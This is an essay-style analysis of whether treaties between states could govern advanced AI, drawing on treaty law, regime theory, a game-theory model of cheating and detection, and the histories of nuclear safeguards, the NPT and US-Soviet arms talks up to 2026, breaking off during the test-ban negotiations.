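# Can Treaties Between States Govern Advanced AI?

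## How treaty regimes are supposed to create order

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Over the past century, states have used treaties to cap nuclear arsenals, ban chemical and biological weapons, and phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Several researchers now propose treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from one design, a ceiling on the computing power that anyone in the member states may use to train an AI model.

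Supporters of a treaty on advanced AI point to earlier treaties. Liberal internationalism is the view that states can secure lasting cooperation through agreed rules and shared institutions, and its proponents cite the weapons and ozone treaties as proof. Those successes support the case for an AI treaty only if their causes are also present for AI. The earlier treaties may have succeeded because governments wanted limits and had the power to impose them. They may also have succeeded because some of the technologies are hard to hide.

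A treaty regime is a treaty together with the bodies, inspections, meetings and habits that have grown up around it and keep it working. Writers use the term "rules-based order" when states mostly follow agreed rules, even when breaking one would benefit them in the short run.

### How a treaty binds a state, and how a state leaves

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition, 1980) sets out the rules for treaties between states. Negotiators completed it in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980, after 35 states had ratified it. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A "protocol" or a "pact" can therefore be a treaty, but a summit declaration that governments keep outside international law is not.

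A state usually becomes bound in two steps. First its representative signs the text. Signature alone can bind the state if the negotiators agreed that it would (article 12 of the Vienna Convention), but many treaties also require ratification, a formal act by which the state confirms its consent (article 14). The interval gives the state time to seek domestic approval. The United States signed the Vienna Convention itself in April 1970, but the President did not ask the Senate for its consent to ratification until November 1971, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). Between signing and ratifying, a state is only required not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join (article 18). The treaty normally sets the date on which it enters into force or the number of ratifications required.

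Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith (article 26) and may not use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so (article 27). A narrow exception applies if a state's consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties (article 46). Treaties bind states, so a government that accepts limits on a technology developed by private firms still needs laws, regulators and courts to make those firms comply. A treaty also creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it (article 34), so a country that stays outside may carry on as before.

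Leaving a treaty is easiest when it has an exit clause. Article 54 allows a party to withdraw on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, under article 56 no party may leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that leaves on either of those grounds must give twelve months' notice. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a "fundamental change of circumstances" that the parties did not foresee, that removes an essential basis of their consent, and that radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke article 62 if its own breach caused the change.

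Finke applies these articles to an AI treaty and suggests that article 62 might be satisfied if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. This seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty would discuss outsiders at length and so would have foreseen the danger. An express withdrawal clause is more reliable, and Finke recommends one with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to put up a large data centre. That is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 agreements.

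Treaty law gives the victim of a breach little beyond permission to stop complying. Under article 60, a serious violation of a two-party treaty entitles the other side to suspend or end it. In a treaty with many parties, a state may suspend its own performance if the violation radically changes every party's position, as tends to happen when one member of an arms treaty rearms. The state must ordinarily also notify the others and wait three months (article 65). Something other than legal force must therefore explain why a government would keep a rule when it would gain from breaking it.

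### Why states might keep their word

G. John Ikenberry, a Princeton political scientist and leading defender of liberal internationalism, described it to Lindsay in *A New U.S. Grand Strategy* as a vision of order "marked by openness, loosely rule-based relations, and progressive social purposes". Its content has changed over time. Ikenberry's *Liberal Internationalism 3.0* (2009) distinguishes between the version of Woodrow Wilson, the American president during the First World War, the American-led order of the Cold War, and a later, only partly realised form that would depend less on a single leading state.

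Most of the detailed mechanisms come from another American political scientist, Robert Keohane. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepts the assumptions of the rival school, realism, whose adherents explain world politics by the power and self-interest of states. He argues that even selfish, calculating governments can cooperate wherever they share some interests. The book is about trade, money and oil among rich market economies, where a broken promise costs money. It is an open question how much of the argument applies to arms control, where a broken promise may lead to war.

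Regimes are supposed to create order first by improving information. Keohane borrows the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, so they offer a low price. Owners of sound cars refuse it, and sales that would have suited both sides never happen. Governments have the same difficulty judging each other's promises. A regime can ease it by setting a standard against which to measure conduct and by giving all members roughly the same facts. Talk alone does not help, because a cheat would say the same things as an honest partner. Keohane cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who saw in 1960 that a country with no plan for a surprise attack could not prove it by saying so and would have to open its forces to outside monitoring, which arms controllers call verification. Secrecy therefore makes a government's promises less credible.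 American officials complain that their government leaks, but foreigners find a leaky government easier to believe than a closed one.

Governments also have more reason to obey a treaty if they expect to need it again. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. A quota would please them but break the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the time. The government expects to need GATT next year, when it wants foreign markets opened to its semiconductors, so it may refuse the quota. This can work even if its partners don't punish the quota itself. That matters because retaliation hurts whoever carries it out, and when Keohane wrote, members had used GATT's formal procedure for it only once, without success.

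Reputation does more to make states comply. A government that breaks one agreement finds the next harder to get, because partners judge promises by past conduct. This harm falls on the offender, whereas every state shares the general damage to respect for law. Keohane notes in a footnote that the incentive operates only when a state's acts are not secret and the others keep the capability to retaliate, conditions that matter a great deal for weapons. Finke names reputation as the main reason to comply with an AI treaty between great powers that cannot switch off each other's computers. Finke also sees a weakness in this incentive, because a good reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and nobody knows whether they would.

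Regimes also make bargaining easier. A standing forum and a secretariat spare governments from starting over with each dispute, and officials who meet regularly come to know whom they can trust. When a regime covers several issues, a government can give way on one in return for help on another. Keohane predicts that a regime is easier to keep than to create, since members would otherwise have to build a replacement. An imperfect regime can therefore outlive the conditions that produced it. The same reasoning is discouraging for AI, because a regime for it has yet to be built. Keohane observes that founding a regime may take a dominant state or a sudden, severe crisis, such as the one that led oil-importing countries to set up the International Energy Agency.

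The remaining mechanism is self-restraint by the strongest state. Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) examines the settlements after great wars, when the winner suddenly holds far more power than anyone else. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or bind itself and them through institutions. If it chooses institutions, it accepts limits on its own power, and in return weaker states accept an order that suits the winner and will outlast its lead. Weaker states can tolerate losing a particular dispute because the rules "limit the returns to power". On this account, the United States chose institutions between 1944 and 1951, with the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and the NATO alliance.

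Realists are unpersuaded, and Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts the whole idea of binding institutions. Even if Ikenberry is right, the mechanism transfers poorly to AI, because he expects it to work best between democracies and where one state is far ahead. The two leading AI powers are the United States and China, which is not a democracy, and Finke assumes an American lead of only months.

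### A two-state example

The prisoners' dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows how several of these mechanisms work together. Suppose states A and B have agreed not to build a certain weapon. Every year, each state either complies or cheats without knowing what the other has chosen. The payoffs below come from Keohane, and a higher number is a better result for that state.

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
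|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If there is only one year and B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by keeping the limit and 2 by cheating. Cheating is better for A either way, and B can reason the same way. So both cheat and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the limit. This can happen even if neither government is wicked or foolish and both sincerely prefer a world with the limit.

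Now let the game go on year after year with no fixed end. Write δ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of payoff a year from now. Suppose too that each state keeps the limit until it sees the other cheat, and from then on cheats for good. If A keeps the limit for ever, it gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A cheats, it gets 4 in the first year. B then sees the breach and gives up the limit, and A gets 2 in every later year, which makes

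4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the limit is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), and this simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. For other payoffs the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where T is the payoff from cheating a partner who keeps the limit (here 4), R is the payoff when both keep it (3), and P is the payoff when both cheat (2).

A government does better by showing restraint if it values next year at least half as much as this one. Cheating brings a single immediate gain, followed by a loss every year afterward. Each year's loss is no larger than that gain, so the losses deter only a government that cares enough about the future. A larger gain from cheating raises the threshold. If T were 4.5 instead of 4, the government would have to value next year at least 0.6 times as much as this one.

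δ reflects both a government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A government may value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, but if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the game will continue, its effective δ is 0.45, and it cheats. Keohane remarks that sudden violence is unlikely to cut the game short among rich trading partners, where force is of little use. Military rivals lack that assurance, because a weapon or an AI system that let one side win outright would end the game at the moment of cheating, and the years of punishment meant to deter cheating would never come.

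The example has also assumed that B always notices a breach. Suppose B has only a chance q of discovering it each year, and A goes on collecting 4 until B discovers it. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). With certain detection the threshold is one half, as before. With one chance in four it is 0.8, with one in ten about 0.91, and with no chance at all even a very patient government does better by cheating. Delay has a similar effect. If discovery is certain but always takes five years, δ has to be about 0.87. Inspectors and satellites are useful because they raise q and shorten the delay.

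Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A expects B to cheat every year, A's best reply is to cheat every year too, so two suspicious states can stay stuck at a payoff of 2 indefinitely. Restraint can also fail if the states know which round is the last, because nothing can deter cheating in that round and the temptation may then spread back to earlier ones, though Keohane doubts that real governments would reason that far. The threat can be milder than permanent retaliation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found that "tit for tat", a strategy of starting with restraint and then copying the other side's last move, did well in a variety of situations. With the payoffs in the table, and if B sees breaches at once, tit for tat needs the same δ of one half.

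### Signing, obeying and changing course

To say that a treaty "worked" can mean that states signed and ratified it, that they are obeying it, or that they are doing something they would not have done without it.

A state's compliance with a treaty is weak evidence that the treaty changed its conduct. A landlocked country that joins a ban on submarines will comply perfectly without changing anything it does. Keohane calls such cases harmony, in which each state's preferred policy already suits the others, and distinguishes them from cooperation, which requires somebody to adjust. He quotes the lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. That may well be true, but it would also be true if governments promised only what they already intended to do.

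A treaty can also change a great deal even when its members break it. If a state would have built 1,000 missiles but accepts a limit of 100 and builds 120, it has violated the treaty but still built 880 fewer missiles. Members may also comply with a treaty's wording while evading its purpose. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American governments that wanted to protect manufacturers could have imposed import quotas alone, but quotas would have conflicted with GATT. They often chose "voluntary" export restraints instead, which required laborious negotiations with the exporting countries. GATT thus changed how these governments protected manufacturers but left much of the protection in place.

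A rule's effect is clearer when a government keeps it to its own disadvantage. Keohane's example is the United States, which followed the Bretton Woods monetary rules for some years even though they limited its freedom of action, then broke them in August 1971. Even in this case, we have to judge what the United States would have done without the rules, because nobody can observe that directly. Statistical studies try to estimate it across many treaties.

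### The states or the technology

One objection to this whole line of thought is that rules create order only when backed by state agency, meaning a state's will to accept a limit and its power to make companies, armed forces and citizens keep it. Technology properties, such as how visible a technology is, how scarce its inputs are and how easily people can copy it, would then matter little, because governments that want a limit will find a way to check it and those that do not will ignore even an obvious breach. Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America’s retreat?*, grants that treaties have some binding force of their own but argues that law among states needs a leading power able and willing to enforce it. Ikenberry partly concedes the point, telling Lindsay that a liberal order requires power behind it, from one country or a group, and has no easy fallback if Washington withdraws.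 More recently, in the Asia Experts Forum's *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry called a collapse of that order more likely than before, while the essay *Can the Liberal Order Survive America’s Retreat?* (2026) predicts a patchwork of regional orders with weak global institutions at the centre. If the objection is right, the physical differences between AI and uranium are secondary, and the prospects of an AI treaty depend mainly on what the American and Chinese governments want and can enforce.

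We can test this by asking two questions about each treaty. Did the states want the limit and have the power to impose it at home? Did the technology make breaches visible? In the two-state example, the payoffs and δ represent what governments want, and q represents visibility. Only treaties where the two answers differ can help us separate the explanations. These are limits that held although cheating was easy to hide, and limits that failed although everybody could see the breach.

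## Nuclear materials and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until it lost a war in 1991. Yet more than 180 countries have promised never to build nuclear weapons, and nearly all have kept that promise.

Any country that wants a nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in practice either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Uranium ore is common, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb uses. An enrichment plant has to raise that share to about 90% for a modern weapon. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to breed it in a reactor and then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Knowledge of bomb design has spread widely since 1945, so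 controls have concentrated on these plants and what they produce.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at control came when only the United States had the bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented an American plan to the United Nations. Its core came from consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they relied more on a new international body that would run the dangerous work itself than on inspecting national programmes.

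In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called this body the Atomic Development Authority. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control, own or manage every plant that could make fissile material in dangerous amounts, and license and inspect the rest. Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. Because only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, any such plant in national hands would be a breach, and inspectors would not have to guess whether a government wanted it for electricity or for bombs. The plan would thus use law to provide the distinguishability that the technology lacked, meaning the ease with which others can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one.

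The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" and insisted that no great power could veto them. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left a short response window, the period in which others can still answer a breach. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working.

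Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and only then discuss how to check the ban. He also refused to give up the veto, which protected the Soviet Union from being outvoted in a UN where most members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. The American ambassador in Moscow dismissed the counter-proposal as a way to obscure "the basic issue, which is inspection" (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

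Stalin did make some concessions on that issue. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would keep his veto. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister, Molotov, publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped them.

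Baruch's manner did not help. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* describes him giving Gromyko three days to agree. It adds that a state willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to be punished for it. Still, better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up the American ones. Nuclear technology has never been as easy to control as it was in 1946, when one country had the bomb and there were very few plants to watch. The attempt still failed, because neither leading state wanted the limit on terms the other could accept.

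### The bargain in the treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) sets out the main duties. The treaty defines "nuclear-weapon states" as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anybody or help others make them. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international checks, called safeguards, on all its peaceful nuclear material.

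In return, all members keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to take part in the exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI also obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical targets, and members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have not met this obligation.

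The treaty leaves reactors and enrichment plants under national control. A member may lawfully build most of what a bomb programme needs, as long as it declares the material and does not divert it. This makes breakout possible, meaning an open or secret rush to acquire what the treaty forbids. A member can also withdraw on three months' notice under article X if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. That is a month less than Finke recommends for an AI treaty.

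The IAEA, founded in 1957, is older than the NPT. It promotes nuclear energy and checks that nobody turns it to military use, and some writers want to copy it for AI. Its 35-member board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, where the same five nuclear-weapon states hold the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

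### How safeguards work

A state under safeguards first gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant and a list of the nuclear material in it. It then reports all material that arrives, leaves or changes form.

Material accountancy tests those reports, much as a stocktaking tests a shop's books. At regular intervals the operator measures everything in the plant and compares the result with what the records imply. The gap is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

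MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the previous count, X is everything the plant has received or produced since then, Y is everything that has left it, and PE is the stock measured at the new count. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, so the MUF should be zero. The MUF is almost never zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error.

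Seals and cameras monitor the material between counts. A broken seal is a sign that somebody may have opened the container, and cameras record the routes material would have to take out of the plant. If the seals and cameras fail, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge and must measure the material again. Inspectors visit the plant to compare its books with the state's reports, weigh and test a random sample of items, and check the seals and recordings.

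Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. Work with uranium or plutonium releases invisible particles, and a laboratory can determine the uranium's enrichment level from a few of them. In 2003 such samples showed highly enriched uranium at sites where Iran had declared none, but they could not show who had enriched it. Iran blamed contaminated centrifuge parts from abroad, and tests on Pakistani equipment mostly supported that explanation.

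The agency sets its inspection goals in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it is useful in a weapon. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a bomb, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity of ready-to-use plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a prepared state could turn it into bomb parts in weeks.

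The safeguards system is large. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the past year and checked more than 1,400 sites, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. About 250,000 significant quantities of nuclear material were under safeguards.

### When the measurement error is bigger than a bomb

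Consider a reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the capacity of the plant Japan has been building at Rokkasho. If 1% of the fuel is plutonium, 8,000 kg of plutonium pass through it each year, or 1,000 significant quantities. Suppose the plant began the year with 500 kg, received 8,000 kg, shipped 7,900 kg and now holds 560 kg. Then

MUF = (500 + 8,000 − 7,900) − 560 = 40 kg.

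The accounts show 40 kg missing, which is five significant quantities. If the standard error of the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1% of the year's throughput, about what the IAEA expects of such plants, it comes to 80 kg. That is ten times the significant quantity and twice the missing amount. Even if no material had been diverted, the plant would show a shortfall of at least 40 kg in about three years out of ten.

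The agency could raise an alarm only for large shortfalls. To limit false alarms to 5%, it would have to set the threshold at 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. A thief would then have to take twice that, about 263 kg or 33 significant quantities, for an alarm to be 95% likely.

Monthly counts help because less material passes through between counts. With 667 kg a month and the same 1% error, σ falls to 6.7 kg and the loss that inspectors would almost certainly notice falls to 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. A thief could also spread the theft of 8 kg over twelve months, which would raise the chance of an alarm in any one month only from 5% to about 6%.

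For this reason the IAEA does not rely on accountancy alone at large plants. It also uses its own instruments, cameras and seals, and keeps inspectors on site while the plant is running. Few countries have such plants, and safeguards are much stronger where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies. But even though nuclear material is the most controllable dangerous material we know, inspectors at large plants cannot confirm from the accounts alone that nobody has taken enough for a bomb.

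### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq showed that a state could also evade the accounting of declared material by enriching uranium in secret. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a secret enrichment programme. Iraq had built large electromagnetic separators, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then largely abandoned, and was also working on centrifuges. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a rushed effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel between inspections.

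Inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its workshops for centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or less in some cases, and take environmental samples there. But the protocol is voluntary, so the states that worry inspectors most can decline it.

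### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples indicated several operations over a longer period, and satellite pictures suggested that there were two hidden waste sites. The agency asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea responded the next month by giving notice that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect.

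A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal from the treaty for the second time, claiming that it needed to give only the one day's notice remaining from its first announcement. The other members have never formally settled whether this was valid. North Korea has since tested six bombs, and IAEA director general Grossi reported in November 2026 that it was enlarging its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

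Verification worked here at almost every stage. In terms of the two-state example, q was high, but no one could impose a penalty that the North Korean government was unwilling to accept. An attack would have risked a war that could destroy Seoul, and China would not cut off North Korea because it feared the country would collapse.

### Iran under attack

In a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60%. By June 2025 it had about 440.9 kg at that level, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, according to IAEA estimates in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. At 60% enrichment, that stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is 10.6 times the significant quantity of 25 kg and so consistent with the estimate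 of ten weapons.

That month the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. UN News (2025) reported that Iran's parliament had voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany began restoring UN sanctions through the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 deal. An inspection agreement that Egypt had brokered in September 2025 collapsed within three months. American and Israeli airstrikes began a second war on 28 February 2026. Iranian lawmakers responded with a bill to leave the NPT, and Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes one of them complaining that the treaty had not protected Iran "from attacks by nuclear powers".

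In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Russia and China can each veto action by the Security Council.

By November inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported. This is not evidence that it had. Inspectors cannot tell whether the uranium is under rubble or Iran has moved it.

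Iran's mission in Vienna argues in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* that the country's safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime. In a joint statement with Russia and China, Iran also demanded an end to attacks and threats before full inspections resume, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. France, Germany, Britain and the United States reply, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi also rejected the security argument, pointing out in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يحذر من «قلق خطير» بشأن منشآت إيران* that inspectors work near the front line in Ukraine. Iran's security fears do not explain why it withholds information about plants that nobody has bombed, though they are easy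 to understand, since an inventory would also show an attacker where to aim.

Iran was still a party to the NPT in late November 2026. The head of its parliament's security committee said that parliament was ready to pass an exit law as soon as the leadership decided to leave (Vesti.bg, *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*, 2026). If Iran leaves, it can cite the bombing of safeguarded sites as the "extraordinary event" the treaty requires for withdrawal, a stronger claim than North Korea's in 2003.

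The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also ended outside knowledge of its stockpile. Before June 2025, inspectors knew the stockpile's size to a fraction of a kilogram. Other governments may notice that North Korea left the treaty, built bombs and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and suffered two wars. Washington would answer that Iran's enrichment, not its treaty membership, led to the attacks. Even so, a government deciding whether to open its plants to inspectors now has to consider whether doing so would make it safer.

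### The 2026 Review Conference

The quarrel over Iran also dominated the 2026 NPT review conference, a meeting that the treaty's members hold about every five years. It ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The 191 parties did not reach consensus even on a weakened text, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

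The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption.

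In trying to reach agreement, negotiators had already dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", any expression of concern about North Korea, and a direct call for American and Russian talks on replacing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

Each of the three failures had a regional dispute behind it. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. But *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) also finds divisions across disarmament,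 non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

A failed conference is a poor measure of whether the treaty restrains its members, because it does not change their legal duties and one state out of 191 can block consensus. The missing uranium in Iran is a much more serious sign that the treaty may not be restraining its members.

### Scarce material and strong patrons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The difference between his forecast and the outcome is weak evidence of what the NPT changed. We can also learn from statistical studies and from the histories of countries that took steps towards a bomb and then stopped.

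The scarcity of fissile material made it possible to stop nuclear weapons programmes. A programme needs special plants and usually takes years, so other governments have time to discover it and object. Scarcity also lets exporters hinder a programme by withholding supplies. In 1974 India tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. These controls slowed programmes but did not cut off all supply. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Centrifuges have also made cheating easier to hide, because a centrifuge plant can fit inside a mountain and needs little electricity.

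South Korea and Taiwan gave in to objections to their nuclear programmes because of pressure from the United States, which protected them both, rather than because of scarcity. South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s but cancelled the purchase after the United States, whose troops defended it, threatened the alliance. Taiwan pursued a secret programme while under safeguards. In 1988 a senior engineer defected to the United States with evidence of the breach, and the United States made Taiwan shut down the key reactor.

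Japan is the best evidence that a state with plenty of nuclear material can keep refraining from building weapons. It has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, over a thousand significant quantities, and the engineers to make weapons from it. It also has a security guarantee from the United States, and its public strongly opposes nuclear weapons. Written assurances without an alliance have been less reliable. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory under a 1994 agreement in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

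The Soviet Union also helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, despite its rivalry with the United States. It took back spent fuel from reactors it had supplied in Eastern Europe, and in 1967 the two countries submitted identical drafts of the NPT. Ten years later Soviet intelligence spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert, and pressure from both superpowers and others led South Africa to abandon the site. But South Africa had no great power committed to its defence, and it went on to build six bombs. It dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, after Cuban troops had begun to leave neighbouring Angola and the Cold War was ending.

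## American and Russian limits on nuclear arms

The NPT does not cap the arsenals of the nuclear-weapon states, but the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited theirs through separate agreements. They gave up most kinds of nuclear testing in 1963, began to limit long-range missiles in 1972, and agreed in 1987 to destroy an entire class of shorter-range ones. The last limit on their arsenals expired in February 2026.

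### Three inspections or seven

Weapon designers were reluctant to rely on a type of warhead they had never tested, so a test ban seemed likely to slow the arms race. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating one in 1958 and stopped testing during the talks, until the Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume testing.

Other countries can detect an atmospheric nuclear test from far away by the radioactive particles it spreads. An underground test is harder to identify because it can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. In February 1963 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the CIA director that he expected 40 or 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, according to the director's note of the conversation, the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Foster thought that intelligence might explain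 half of them. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest.

The two governments argued for years about how often inspectors could visit. In August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew the offer and said that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". It had some grounds for suspicion, because it had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory the year before.

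The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the United States wanted one visit for every five unexplained events. That meant 12 a year if there were 60 events, as Soviet scientists claimed, and 20 if there were 100. Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in November 1962 that better instruments might bring the number down to eight or ten, but the Soviet side came away believing that he would accept between two and four.

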